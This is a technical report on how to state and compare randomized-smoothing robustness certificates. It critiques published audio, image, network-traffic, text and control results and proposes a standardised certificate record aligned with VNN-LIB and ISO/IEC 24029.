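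| Noise | Gaussian, σ = 0.01 or 0.02 (inferred from conflicting figures) | Gaussian, 0.5 or 1.0, possibly variances | Gaussian, σ = 0.01 by default |
| Attacker | Added to the waveform, $\ell_2$ | Added to the waveform, $\ell_2$ | Added to the waveform, $\ell_2$ |
| Gain policy | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Post-noise transformation | Speech enhancement in some versions | Rescaling and one denoising step | None mentioned |
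| Raw radius | None calculated | 0 to 1.5, in steps of 0.25 | Up to about 0.004, in plots only |
| Signal-relative radius | For attacks only | Missing | Missing |
| Sampling | 16 copies to transcribe, none to certify | $n = 100{,}000$; $n_0$, $\alpha$ and abstentions missing | Up to 100,000 copies, $\alpha = 0.001$ for each bound; abstentions missing |
| Share at the ceiling | Not applicable | Missing | Missing |
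| Arithmetic and generator | Not applicable | Missing | Missing |
| Test inputs | None certified | Number of certified clips missing | 118 speakers, number of clips missing |

The attack limits imply that each spoken-digit input has 16,000 dimensions. Wu and colleagues limit attacks to 0.002 per sample in one test and to an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.253 in another, and $0.002\sqrt{16{,}000} = 0.253$.

None of the three papers states a gain policy. In the 2024 version of the speaker paper, Korzh and colleagues come closest by giving a range for the audio values, but the range is −1 to 1 in one place and 0 to 1 in another. Even the correct range would not tell a reader how loud the clips are.

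### The guarantee for transcriptions

A vote over whole sentences fails for speech recognition, because a hundred noisy copies typically produce a hundred different transcriptions. Olivier and Raj instead ask a yes-or-no question. They fix a sentence $s$ and a threshold $k$, and check whether the word error rate between a noisy transcription and $s$ is below $k$. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in $s$. If the answer is yes with probability at least $p > 0.5$, the ordinary theorem for two classes guarantees that it stays yes for more than half of the noisy transcriptions under any perturbation shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The sentence $s$ is the system's own output, so it may be wrong.

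The system's final answer, however, comes from ROVER, a program that aligns 16 of those noisy transcriptions and takes a vote on each word. Olivier and Raj conclude that the model's prediction stays within the threshold, but the theorem does not establish this for ROVER's combined output.

Suppose nine of the 16 transcriptions each have 20% of their words wrong, and an attack makes the other seven agree on a different sentence of the same length. The errors in the nine can be spread so that three of them are wrong at each of 60% of the positions. At those positions, the attacker's word wins by seven votes to six. The combined transcription then has 60% of its words wrong, although more than half of the individual transcriptions meet a threshold just above 20%. A certificate for the deployed system would have to treat the word vote as part of the classifier, or the system would have to return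 an output the theorem covers.

Olivier and Raj do not calculate radii, so all their paper's robustness results come from attacks. Certification needs tens of thousands of copies, which is more than they could run. For a ten-second utterance, 10,000 copies amount to about 28 hours of audio. They use 16 copies for transcription. Even if 16 fresh copies all met the threshold, the certified radius at $\alpha = 0.001$ would be only $0.38\sigma$, or 0.0038 at $\sigma = 0.01$.

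### The guarantee for speaker identification

Speaker-recognition networks turn a recording into an embedding, a vector of length 1 that represents the voice. The system stores a reference embedding for each enrolled speaker, averaged over five recordings by default, and picks the speaker whose reference is nearest. Korzh and colleagues smooth this system by averaging the embeddings of many noisy copies instead of taking a vote. Let $d$ be the distance from the average embedding to the plane halfway between the nearest reference and the second nearest. Their certified radius is then

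$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{1+d}{2}\right).$$

This formula gives small radii even for easy recordings. If the average embedding matches the speaker's reference exactly and the runner-up's reference is at right angles to it, $d$ is 0.71 and the radius is only $1.05\sigma$. By comparison, a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of $3.81\sigma$.

Korzh and colleagues also published results for the ordinary vote on the same networks in the 2024 version. At $\sigma = 0.01$ the certified accuracy curves reach between 0.035 and 0.04, about ten times as far as with their own method and close to the ceiling of 0.038. They say that their method may suit embedding systems better because it does not need class probabilities, but the vote does not need them either. It only needs the name of the nearest speaker for each noisy copy, which any such system can provide. An author certifying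 identification from a fixed list should normally use the vote.

The theorem also has a gap because it uses only the two nearest references, and a third speaker slightly farther away can have a nearer decision boundary. Suppose three references lie on a circle at 0°, 80° and −121°. A flat boundary splits the noisy copies of the input, and the network maps the 82% on one side to an embedding at −7° and the rest to one at −114°. The average embedding is nearest to the speaker at 0° and second nearest to the speaker at 80°. The published formula gives a radius of $0.99\sigma$, yet a perturbation of $0.92\sigma$ is enough to change the answer to the speaker at −121°. Calculating the radius against every enrolled speaker and keeping the smallest, $0.70\sigma$ here, makes the guarantee valid. The published plots do not show how much their radii would shrink with this correction.

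The stated error rate needs a correction too. The procedure uses one confidence interval for each enrolled speaker and one more for the radius, each with $\alpha = 0.001$. Korzh and colleagues give the total error probability as

$$1-(1-\alpha)^{K+1},$$

where $K$ is the number of speakers. They do not put in their default of 1,118, which gives 67%. The true rate is probably far lower, because the intervals are cautious, but a reader who saw only $\alpha = 0.001$ would assume 0.1% per certificate. Dividing $\alpha$ by 1,119 would bring the total back to 0.1% and, with the full number of copies, lower the radius by only about 0.00006. The procedure also checks the intervals repeatedly as it draws more copies, which the formula ignores.

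The guarantee covers a classifier with a specific list of enrolled speakers. Enrolling another person adds a reference that could be nearer than the old runner-up, so the certificates need recalculating. Korzh and colleagues note that their method does not apply to speaker verification, where the system decides whether a speaker is who they claim to be. A bank's voice login works this way, so these certificates would not cover it. Korzh and colleagues also point out that a certificate for one recording does not extend to another recording of the same person.

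### Whether the radii can be compared

AudioPure's guarantee is the easiest of the three to interpret because it comes from an ordinary vote over ten digits. At the lower noise setting, Wu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 35% at a radius of 0.5. The higher setting gives 16% there and is worse at every radius they list. Their table stops at 1.5, but the ceiling at the lower setting would be about 1.9 if $\sigma = 0.5$ is a standard deviation and $\alpha = 0.001$. The higher setting could only do better beyond that point, so the table omits the range where it might be useful.

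A comparison with other papers requires the level of the clips. The table shows what the published radii would mean at two possible levels.

| Result | Raw radius | If the RMS level is 0.05 | If the RMS level is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits with AudioPure, 35% of clips | 0.5 | 22 dB | 48 dB |
| Speaker identification by vote, ceiling at σ = 0.01 | 0.038 | 49 dB | 75 dB |
| Keyword spotting in the Park study, median at σ = 0.02 | 0.064 | – | 66 dB |

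AudioPure's radius is larger relative to the signal than the Park study's at either RMS level, but it applies to 35% of clips, while the Park median describes a system that certifies 92%. Readers can't tell whether the speaker identification certificate is stronger than the Park study's, because its perturbation relative to the signal is about seven times as large if the RMS level is 0.05 but about a third as large if the level is 1. The transcription paper has no radius to compare. Stating the RMS level would resolve most of the uncertainty for AudioPure and speaker identification, although the tasks would still differ.

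### A guarantee about random changes

*Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of guarantee for software that tells real voices from synthetic ones. It gives an upper limit on the probability that a random change to a clip, such as a gain between −10 and +10 dB, makes the detector wrong. The calculation uses the detector's confidence on thousands of randomly changed copies of the clip. The limit applies to the detector itself, without smoothing, and there is no radius.

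The next table gives the share of clips for which the limit was below 1%. The test used 300 clips that the detector had classified correctly before the change.

| Random change | Share of clips |
|---|---|
| Low-pass filter, cutoff 2.5 to 3 kHz | 99.0% |
| Gain, −10 to +10 dB | 98.7% |
| Gain, −10 to +20 dB | 89.3% |
| Pitch, up to 6 semitones either way | 61.3% |
| Background noise, 15 to 30 dB below the speech | 38.7% |
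| Reverberation from recorded rooms | 8.7% |

Waveform smoothing barely covers these changes. But a limit of 1% still allows one setting in a hundred to fail, and an attacker can look for that setting. The method suits accidental changes if they follow the assumed distribution.

Kushnir and colleagues also report shares for a limit of 0.001%, usually from 20,000 draws per clip, with an error rate of one in a million. Counting failures in 20,000 draws cannot support a limit that low. If one setting in 2,000 fooled the detector, the draws would miss every such setting about once in 22,000 runs, far more often than the error rate allows. Even with no failures, counting would give a limit of about 0.07%. The 0.001% limit depends on an approximation of how much the detector's confidence varies, which can fail when errors are rare.

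For speech generators, the certificates limit the probability that a synthetic clip passes as real. For the commercial generator ElevenLabs, this limit fell from 33.1% to 20.0% after the detector was trained on some ElevenLabs output. The table gives an error rate of one in a million for both limits, but the paper's formula gives about 0.4% for the 20.0% limit.

A report of this kind should give the distribution of changes instead of the norm, and the limit on the probability instead of the radius. Its percentages should not go in the same column as certified accuracy from smoothing, because that accuracy covers every perturbation within the radius.

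### A results statement

Most readers will see only a sentence or two from the record. The table shows an inadequate statement of the Speech Commands result and a version suitable for publication.

| Inadequate | Adequate |
|---|---|
| Our keyword spotter is certifiably robust to noise. It achieves 92.1% certified accuracy with a median radius of 0.064. | On 5,074 one-second clips at 16 kHz, scaled to an RMS level of 1, the majority vote of our network under Gaussian waveform noise (σ = 0.02, nothing applied afterwards) was correct with a positive certified radius for 92.1% of clips, averaged over three training seeds. The median radius, an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.064 on the scaled waveform or 65.9 dB below the clip, is the largest that 10,000 noisy copies can certify at an error rate of 0.1% per clip. |

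## Adapt the record to images, text, network data and control

The proof behind randomized smoothing requires only that the input be a vector, so the record should work for any input that software can write as a list of numbers. Inputs other than audio need more care over what scale the numbers are on and whether a small distance between two vectors matches a change that someone could make.

### Images

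Cohen and colleagues measure pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 values. A perturbation of length $R$ that changes $k$ values equally changes each one by

$$\frac{255\,R}{\sqrt{k}}$$

of the 255 brightness steps. At $R = 1$ this gives 80 steps for ten values and 25 steps for a hundred, as in the conversion that Cohen and colleagues print. They write "pixel" where they must mean one colour value, because changing all three values of a pixel equally allows only 147 steps. The radius of 0.5 in their main ImageNet result covers one-step changes in at most 16,256 values, or about 11% of the photograph. A one-step change to every value has a length of 1.52.

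If an author leaves the pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, the radii become 255 times larger and a reader will notice. Most image software also standardises the pixels, which is easier to miss. It subtracts each colour channel's dataset mean and divides by the channel's standard deviation. For ImageNet, the standard deviations are 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue.

Cohen and colleagues add the noise before standardising, to keep radii in the original pixel scale. In their implementation, standardisation is the first layer of the base classifier. *architectures.py*, a file from another public project, puts it in the same place. The file also includes a layer that only subtracts the averages, with a warning to certify with the same layer used in training. Both layers come after the noise, so a report should list them as post-noise transformations.

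Suppose that an author standardises first, then adds noise and reports a radius of 0.5. Let $\delta_r$, $\delta_g$ and $\delta_b$ be the changes to the three channels in the original scale. The certificate covers them if

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lVert\delta_r\rVert_2^2}{0.229^2} + \frac{\lVert\delta_g\rVert_2^2}{0.224^2} + \frac{\lVert\delta_b\rVert_2^2}{0.225^2}} < 0.5.$$

The largest ball inside this region has a radius of $0.5 \times 0.224 = 0.112$. A single green value can change by 28 steps, compared with 127 if the author had added the noise first. The printed radius is the same in both cases, but the guarantee is about 4.5 times weaker, or about five times weaker for CIFAR-10, where the divisors are close to 0.2.

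Cohen and colleagues had to standardise CIFAR-10 images before adding noise when they compared smoothing with an earlier certification method, because that method's published networks expected pixels already divided by 0.225. The noise level of 0.6 in that comparison therefore equals 0.135 in the original scale. Their appendix warns that some CIFAR-10 radii are not comparable with the rest of the paper, but the warning accompanies a different comparison, in which they only subtracted 0.5 from each pixel. It belongs with the first comparison, because dividing the pixels changes distances and subtracting a constant does not.

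Resolution affects a radius much as the length of an audio clip does. Larger images tolerate more noise, and Cohen and colleagues prove a precise version of this. Any smoothed classifier for small images with noise level $\sigma$ can be adapted to images twice as wide and twice as high by adding noise with standard deviation $2\sigma$ and then averaging each two-by-two block of pixels. Averaging four independent draws halves their standard deviation, so the base classifier receives the same noise distribution as before. The votes are therefore unchanged while the noise level has doubled, so the radius doubles.

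A radius of 0.5 at 56 by 56 pixels therefore corresponds to 2.0 at 224 by 224. The larger image has 16 times as many values and four times the norm, so both radii are the same size relative to their images and allow the same root-mean-square change per value. Authors who compare results across resolutions should give the number of values with every radius.

The same argument applies when a system shrinks each photograph before adding the noise. Averaging blocks of $k$ by $k$ pixels divides the length of any perturbation by at least $k$, so a radius of $R$ on the small image guarantees a radius of at least $kR$ on the full-size image. This holds only if the software does not round the averages to whole brightness steps before adding the noise. Most resizing software weights the pixels differently, and each weighting needs its own calculation.

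### Network traffic

An intrusion detector looks for attacks in network flows. A flow is the traffic of one connection, and the detector receives features that summarize it, such as the number of packets and the delays between them. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) smooths detectors built from language models with eight billion parameters. Software writes the features into a text prompt, and the model replies with a class, such as normal traffic or a type of attack.

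Li sorts the features by how much control an attacker has over them. An attacker can directly set packet sizes, port numbers and TCP flags, which are on/off markers in a packet's header. The attacker can only indirectly influence averages that also depend on the other machine, and cannot influence the server's replies. Li adds noise only to the directly controllable features. The table shows the main fields for one image result and one traffic result, both at $\sigma = 0.25$.

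| Field | ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues | CIC-IDS-2018 traffic, Li |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed classifier | Majority vote of a ResNet-50 network | Majority vote of LLaMA3-8B, fine-tuned on noisy flows |
| Certified vector | Colour image, 150,528 values | 14 of 25 flow features, with the other 11 fixed |
| Scaling | Pixels from 0 to 1 | Described in two ways |
| Noise | Gaussian on every value | Gaussian on the 14 features |
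| Attacker | Any change within an $\ell_2$ radius | Up to 0.05 per feature ($\ell_\infty$), certified in $\ell_2$ |
| Post-noise transformation | Channel standardisation | Clipping to protocol limits, then conversion to a prompt |
| Certified accuracy | 49% at 0.5 | 76.2% at 0.05, 69.4% at 0.187 |
| Sampling | $n_0 = 100$, $n = 100{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.001$ | $n_0 = 20$, $n = 200$, $\alpha = 0.001$ |
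| Test inputs | 500, every hundredth validation image | 160, with 40 from each class |

Li compares an attack that can change every feature by 0.05 with certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.05, but warns that this is only a consistency check. Changing 14 features by 0.05 each gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $0.05\sqrt{14} \approx 0.187$, so Li also reports certified accuracy at that radius. For Qwen3-8B, the other language model in the study, certified accuracy drops from 67.5% at radius 0.05 to 55.0% at radius 0.187.

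Li's threat model also includes attacks of 0.15 and 0.30 per feature. An attack of 0.15 per feature can have an $\ell_2$ length of up to 0.56. With 200 copies and $\sigma = 0.25$, the largest possible radius is 0.456, so no flow could be certified against an attack of that length, however stable the model is. The median radius on CIC-IDS-2018 is also 0.456, so at least half of the certified flows are at this ceiling. Li used so few copies because each one requires a run of the language model.

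The scaling field matters more here than the gain does in audio, because each feature has its own scale. The paper describes dividing each feature by its range in one passage and by its standard deviation in another. If a packet count runs from 0 to 10,000 with a standard deviation of 200, a radius of 0.187 allows a change of 1,870 packets when scaling by range and 37 when scaling by standard deviation.

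### Whether the ball contains real traffic

Many points in Li's certified ball cannot occur in real traffic. The noise changes each feature independently, so it can make the smallest packet in a flow larger than the average packet. Li points out that these points do not weaken the guarantee, which still covers all the real traffic inside the ball.

Real changes that fall outside the ball are a bigger problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, switching a binary TCP flag is a perturbation of length 1. Li argues that the certificate is conservative for flags, because switching one exceeds every radius the paper reports. But the certificate therefore covers no flow with a switched flag, and Li lists flags among the features that an attacker can set. The $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 also excludes a switched flag. In another of Li's datasets, the protocol has three possible values spaced 0.5 apart, so no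 change of protocol fits below the ceiling either.

Port numbers do fit, but the distances between them don't measure how differently the services behave. If the software divides ports by 65,535, moving from port 80 (ordinary web traffic) to port 443 (encrypted web traffic) is a change of about 0.006, while moving from port 80 to port 50,000 is a change of 0.76. The usual alternative, one-hot encoding, gives each category its own value of 0 or 1, so every change of category has a length of $\sqrt{2}$. Li left out two well-known datasets because this kind of encoding made it unclear which numbers the attacker controls. In one of them, the encoding turns 48 features into 122.

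An attacker's action can also indirectly change features that Li holds fixed. If a flow has ten packets spread evenly over nine seconds and the attacker sends an eleventh within that time, the average gap between packets drops from 1 second to 0.9. In CIC-IDS-2018, Li classes this average as only indirectly controllable and adds no noise to it, so the theorem does not apply to the changed flow, even if the packet count has barely changed. An author can check for this by altering real traffic, recomputing all the features and counting how often the result lies inside the certified region.

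### Certified regions that are not balls

Li's certified region is a ball in 14 dimensions with no width in the other 11. An author can widen it by adding a little noise to the remaining features. If feature $i$ receives noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the certificate covers every perturbation for which

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}} < \Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

This is the ordinary theorem applied after dividing each feature by its own $\sigma_i$. The region is an ellipsoid, like the one that standardisation produced for images.

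Li ran almost this experiment, with noise of 0.25 on the controllable features and 0.05 on the fixed ones. Certified accuracy changed by at most two points in six comparisons. Li claimed only the narrower guarantee, but the same votes also support the ellipsoidal one. After a unanimous vote of 200 copies, that guarantee covers a change of up to 0.091 in a fixed feature if nothing else changes, which may be enough to cover some side effects of an extra packet.

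Adding equal noise to all the features gives an even wider guarantee. Li trained separate models for this and certified them at a radius of 0.05. With LLaMA3-8B, certified accuracy on CIC-IDS-2018 was 57%, compared with 76% when only the controllable features had noise. On HIKARI-2021, a dataset of encrypted traffic, it was higher with noise on all the features, at 99% compared with 82%.

For an ellipsoid, the report should give every $\sigma_i$. If it also gives a single radius, this should be the shortest half-axis, because the certificate holds in every direction only up to that distance.

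Other kinds of noise produce other shapes. Suppose that the software adds noise drawn evenly from the range $-\lambda$ to $\lambda$ to each value. The noisy copies then fill a cube with sides of $2\lambda$. A perturbation slides the cube, and the part that no longer overlaps the original is at most $\lVert\delta\rVert_1/2\lambda$ of its volume, where $\lVert\delta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes. The winning class can lose no more than that share of the votes, so its majority is safe if

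$$\lVert\delta\rVert_1 < 2\lambda\left(p_A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

This region is diamond-shaped, and its radius cannot exceed $\lambda$, however many copies the certifier samples. On the image scale, an $\ell_1$ radius of 1.0 allows 255 values to change by one step each, whereas an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0 allows about 65,000 to do so.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) certified 42% of ImageNet images at an $\ell_1$ radius of 2.0 with uniform noise, compared with 26% for the best earlier method. The Gaussian results of Cohen and colleagues also apply to this norm, because a perturbation's $\ell_2$ length never exceeds its $\ell_1$ length, but they give only 19% at the same radius. Uniform noise is therefore much better against attackers who make large changes to a few pixels.

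### Text

Language models convert tokens, which are words or fragments of words, into vectors called embeddings. A researcher can add Gaussian noise to these vectors, and the theorem then gives a valid radius. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, explain why this radius is a poor measure of robustness to changes in wording. Usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a certified region belong to a real sentence, whereas almost any vector of pixel values is an image. They call this problem the embedding gap.

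An embedding can also place sentences with different meanings close together. Casadio and colleagues consider a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. A language model rephrased one such question to ask whether the listener enjoys conversation. If both embeddings lie in the certified region, the certificate guarantees that the chatbot will wrongly treat the second question as asking whether it is human.

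An embedding radius limits how far the word vectors move, not how many words change. Opposites can lie close together because they appear in similar sentences. If "good" lies 0.4 from "bad" and 0.9 from "superb", a radius of 0.5 covers the swap that reverses the meaning but not the one that preserves it. A radius of 0.9 covers five swaps of length 0.4, since $0.4\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$, but not a single swap of length 1. Inserting a word can move the input even further. If the classifier receives one vector per position, a new first word shifts every other word by one place. For ten words whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, this moves the sentence by about 4.6.

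Casadio and colleagues recommend building the region from sentences instead. They generate rephrasings of a sentence, embed them, and enclose the embeddings in a box, which they rotate to fit more tightly. A deterministic verifier then checks the whole box. In their experiments, the verifier succeeded more often on these boxes than on balls, and the boxes contained more unseen rephrasings. Shrinking a ball makes it easier to verify but leaves fewer sentences inside, so a report on embeddings should give both the share of regions verified and the share of unseen rephrasings that fall inside them.

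An author whose threat is a number of word changes needs random changes to the words themselves. In the simplest version, software deletes each word independently with probability $q$, and the base classifier labels what remains. Suppose an attacker replaces $k$ words. With probability $q^k$ the software deletes all of them, and the classifier receives nothing that the attacker wrote. The attack can affect only the other cases, so the winning share falls by at most $1-q^k$. The majority is safe as long as $q^k > \tfrac{3}{2} - p_A$, which gives

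$$k < \frac{\ln\left(\tfrac{3}{2}-p_A\right)}{\ln q}.$$

The same limit applies to insertions, deletions and any mix of these with substitutions. It bounds the edit distance, the smallest number of such changes that turns one text into the other.

With a deletion probability of $q = 0.9$ and a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies, the certificate covers six edits. More copies would not help, because even $p_A = 1$ gives only 6.6. Raising $q$ to 0.95 increases the limit to 13, but the classifier must then classify a 200-word review from about ten of its words. The record needs the deletion probability instead of $\sigma$, and a whole number of edits and the kinds permitted instead of a radius. It also needs the unit, because six token edits may amount to only two long words.

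An edit certificate can also guarantee a mistake. Adding "not" to "the film was good" is one edit, and it reverses the correct label. If a sentiment classifier is certified against any single edit to the original sentence, it must give both sentences the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. Edit certificates suit tasks where changing a few words cannot change the right answer, such as identifying the language of a page.

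A certificate for a language model can cover changes to numeric inputs without covering changes to text. Li adds noise to numbers before writing them into the prompt, so the guarantee does not cover a rewritten prompt or a new version of the template. The record should include both the template and the rule for reading the class from the model's reply. The models also need training for this noise. On two of the three datasets, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 was between 14% and 57% before this training and between 68% and 100% after it.

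Li also tested models trained on one dataset on flows from another. The models never abstained, and their certified accuracy was 33.3% on three equally common classes. A model that gives every flow the same label would get the same result, so a report should not present a low abstention rate as evidence of robustness without also reporting accuracy.

### Control

A controller makes a series of decisions, and each one affects what its sensors measure next. A certificate for a single observation guarantees only one of those decisions, such as whether a smoothed controller opens or closes a valve after reading the pressure in a tank.

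If the first decision stays the same and nothing else changes, the next state of the tank also stays the same, and the argument repeats for the second reading. Every decision in the run is therefore unchanged if the error in each reading stays below the radius certified at that step. If a step has no certificate, the guarantee ends there. The certificates' error rates add up, so an author should divide $\alpha$ by the number of steps, as for a test set. The result applies only to the states in that run, so a different starting pressure needs new certificates.

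To certify the outcome of a whole episode, the author can instead run the controller many times with one noisy copy of each reading, and count how often the run succeeds, for example by keeping the pressure within limits. If the success probability is at least $p$, an attacker whose changes over the whole episode have a combined length of at most $B$ cannot push it below

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

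The ordinary theorem assumes a single fixed perturbation, but this attacker can choose each change after seeing the earlier steps. The formula still holds if the attacker can alter the readings but not the tank. Once the controller has received a noisy reading, the system behaves the same way whether or not an attack produced that reading. One can therefore work backwards from the last step, replacing all the later steps with a single extra Gaussian value that the attacker shifts by the remaining budget, and apply the worst-case argument again.

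With $\sigma = 0.2$ and a success probability of 99%, a total budget of 0.2 leaves at least 91% of runs successful, and a budget of 0.4 leaves at least 63%. Over 100 steps, a total budget of 0.2 spread evenly allows only 0.02 per reading, whereas a radius of 0.2 for each reading allows a total of almost 2.0. A report on control should therefore state the number of steps, whether the limit applies to each step or to the whole episode, and whether the guarantee covers decisions or success.

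### Heart recordings and spectra

An electrocardiogram recorder stores the heart's voltage as whole numbers, and a calibration constant converts them to millivolts. If one machine uses 1,000 steps per millivolt and another uses 200, applying the first machine's constant to a recording from the second makes the signal five times too small. A radius of 0.064 on the converted signal is then really 0.32 millivolts, so the guarantee looks five times weaker than it is. The reverse mistake makes the guarantee look five times stronger. Neither mistake changes the ratio of the radius to the signal, so checking that ratio won't detect the error.

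Normalising each recording would remove such differences, but the absolute voltage can be part of the diagnosis, because doctors look for shifts of about 0.1 millivolts in one segment of each heartbeat. Authors who normalise should therefore say that the classifier cannot use the absolute voltage, and those who do not should report the calibration constant and how far it may drift.

Spectrometers need a separate calibration at each wavelength, typically done by subtracting a dark reading and dividing by a reading from a white reference. The reference might be 40,000 counts where the lamp is bright and only 2,000 at the edge of the range. A detector error of 100 counts then changes the calibrated spectrum by 0.0025 at the bright wavelength and 0.05 at the dim one. Equal noise on the calibrated values therefore covers far larger detector errors at bright wavelengths than at dim ones. If the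 threat model concerns detector errors, the noise should be added to the detector readings before calibration.

### Which fields change

The fields for the guaranteed classifier, the post-noise transformation, the sampling and the test inputs need no change in any of these cases. The arithmetic field also stays, although random deletion avoids the floating-point problem because it adds no numbers to the input. The table lists the fields that need a new name or new content.

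| Field for audio | What replaces it |
|---|---|
| Gain policy | Scaling or calibration: the pixel range, the divisor for each feature, or the steps per millivolt |
| Rate, length and padding | Resolution, number of features, number of tokens and the tokeniser, or number of steps |
| Attacker | Also the features that must stay fixed, and whether a limit applies to each step or to the total |
| Noise level σ | A separate σ for each feature, the width of uniform noise, or a deletion probability |
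| Raw radius | An inequality if the region is not a ball, or a number of edits |
| Signal-relative radius | The radius per value for images, and "not applicable" for traffic and text |

The share at the ceiling stays in the record, but the author has to calculate the ceiling for the kind of noise used.

The audio format fails for the last two rows of the table. The norm of a list of ports, flags and packet counts has no physical meaning, so a ratio in decibels would be arbitrary. The raw radius can also mislead for discrete data, as it does for TCP flags. Authors should therefore also report the smallest change that can actually occur in each discrete feature, in the same units as the radius.

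## Place the record in existing standards and word the claim correctly

Several standards and checklists already cover parts of the record. The table shows how they treat five things a reader needs to interpret a radius.

| Instrument | Input space | Preprocessing | Norm | Units | Statistical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-LIB 2.0, a format for verification problems | Shape and number type | Only steps inside the network file | Implied by the inequalities | No | No |
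| ISO/IEC 24029-2, clauses on stability | Yes, as a domain with defined attributes | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3, draft | Yes, as a domain | Changes made to the test data | No, only a maximum perturbation | No | A failure threshold, without a confidence level |
| NIST taxonomy of attacks | Terminology only | No | Terminology only | No | No |
| NeurIPS paper checklist | Under general experimental details | Under general experimental details | No | No | Error bars |
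| Drafts for the EU AI Act | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

### The format for deterministic verification

Researchers use VNN-LIB to write problems for deterministic verifiers, which either prove a property of a network or find an input that violates it. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the grammar and exact meaning of the current version. A file declares a network, gives the shape and number type of its inputs and outputs, and lists conditions that together describe a failure, such as that the input lies in a certain region and a wrong class scores highest. If no input meets all the conditions, the network has no such failure in that region.

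Version 2.0 includes multiplication, so an author can write an $\ell_2$ ball as a limit on the sum of 16,000 squared differences. But the conditions would apply to the base classifier $f$, which is the network in the model file. No model file exists for the smoothed classifier $g$, whose answer depends on the probabilities over all possible noise draws. An author could build a very large network that votes over 10,000 fixed draws, but that would be a different classifier, and its answer could differ from $g$'s where the vote is close.

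VNN-LIB 2.0 lets an author set conditions on a value inside the network, such as the log-mel grid. Such a query covers only grids that some waveform produces, whereas a certificate from log-mel smoothing also covers grids that no waveform produces. To describe the whole feature ball, the author has to supply a model file that takes the grid as input.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, uses this format. Cullen and colleagues see the competition as evidence that fair comparisons between certification methods are possible, but note that it excludes randomized smoothing. The competition's scoring could accommodate a small error rate. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so an answer is worth giving if the chance of error is below 6.25%, and $\alpha = 0.001$ is far below that.

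False smoothing certificates would be harder to detect. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed failure only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample, which they check by running the network once. A counterexample to a smoothing certificate is an input where the majority vote changes. Checking it means running the network on thousands of noisy copies, and the result can still be wrong.

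The competition also shows why a record should include software versions. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated region. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool could prove the property within the region while another found a failure just outside it. In 2026, the organisers allowed no tolerance on inputs and ran every counterexample with the same version of ONNX Runtime, the software that executes the network.

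### A machine-readable record

The example below adds a smoothing record to a VNN-LIB declaration. The first block follows the existing grammar, but the other two use invented keywords.

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,16000])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,12]))

(declare-smoothing g
  (base-classifier f (sha256 "..."))
  (decision majority-vote)
  (input-scale waveform (rate-hz 16000))
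  (gain (target-rms 1.0) after-padding each-recording)
  (noise X gaussian (std 0.02))
  (after-noise none)
  (sampling (n0 100) (n 10000) (alpha 0.001))
  (generator philox (seed 7)))

(certificate g
  (input "clip-0001")
  (class 4)
  (votes 10000)
  (norm l2)
  (radius 0.06397))
```

The dimensions, noise and sampling values come from the Speech Commands experiment of Park and colleagues. The clip, the generator and the rule for applying the gain are made up, because the paper omits these details or gives them inconsistently.

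A program could use this file to recompute the radius from the vote count and reject a value that is too large. It could also reject a ranking of two results if the noise was added at different points or the waveforms have different levels. It couldn't do either check with the deterministic file alone.

The `sha256` entry is a fingerprint of the model file, so it changes if anyone replaces the network. VNN-LIB deliberately leaves the model out of the query so that researchers can reuse the query for many networks, but a certificate applies to one trained network and has to identify it.

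VNN-LIB already lets an author accept less than a full proof about the running program. If the author declares the numbers as `real`, the verifier may ignore floating-point rounding, even though this could make the result wrong. Declaring $\alpha$ would similarly let the author accept a stated chance of error.

Standard parsers would reject the invented keywords, so for now the record has to go in a separate file. Roy and colleagues mention a proposal for a standard proof-certificate format, which could include smoothing. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced shared parsers for C++, Python and Julia. Adding support for the record to those parsers would save each research team from writing its own.

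### International standards and paper checklists

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods. Anyone who claims that a network's output is stable must define at least the input space, the output space and the expected property. An accurate comparison of two networks must use the same task, domain and objective.

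This rule would not allow ranking log-mel smoothing against waveform smoothing by their accuracies in the Park study, because the two certificates cover different domains. The stability clauses do not specify a norm, a unit or a gain policy, but an author could include these as attributes of the domain, since ISO/IEC gives the amplitude of an audio signal as an example of an attribute.

Part 3 will cover statistical methods. Its draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires a description of the intended domain, and thresholds set before the assessment. Setting the radius in advance would stop authors from choosing a favourable one after seeing the test results. When a deployed system uses different arithmetic from the tested one, the draft recommends assessing the effect, which the record's arithmetic field requires. ISO/IEC closed the vote on the draft on 28 April 2026 but has not yet published the final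 standard.

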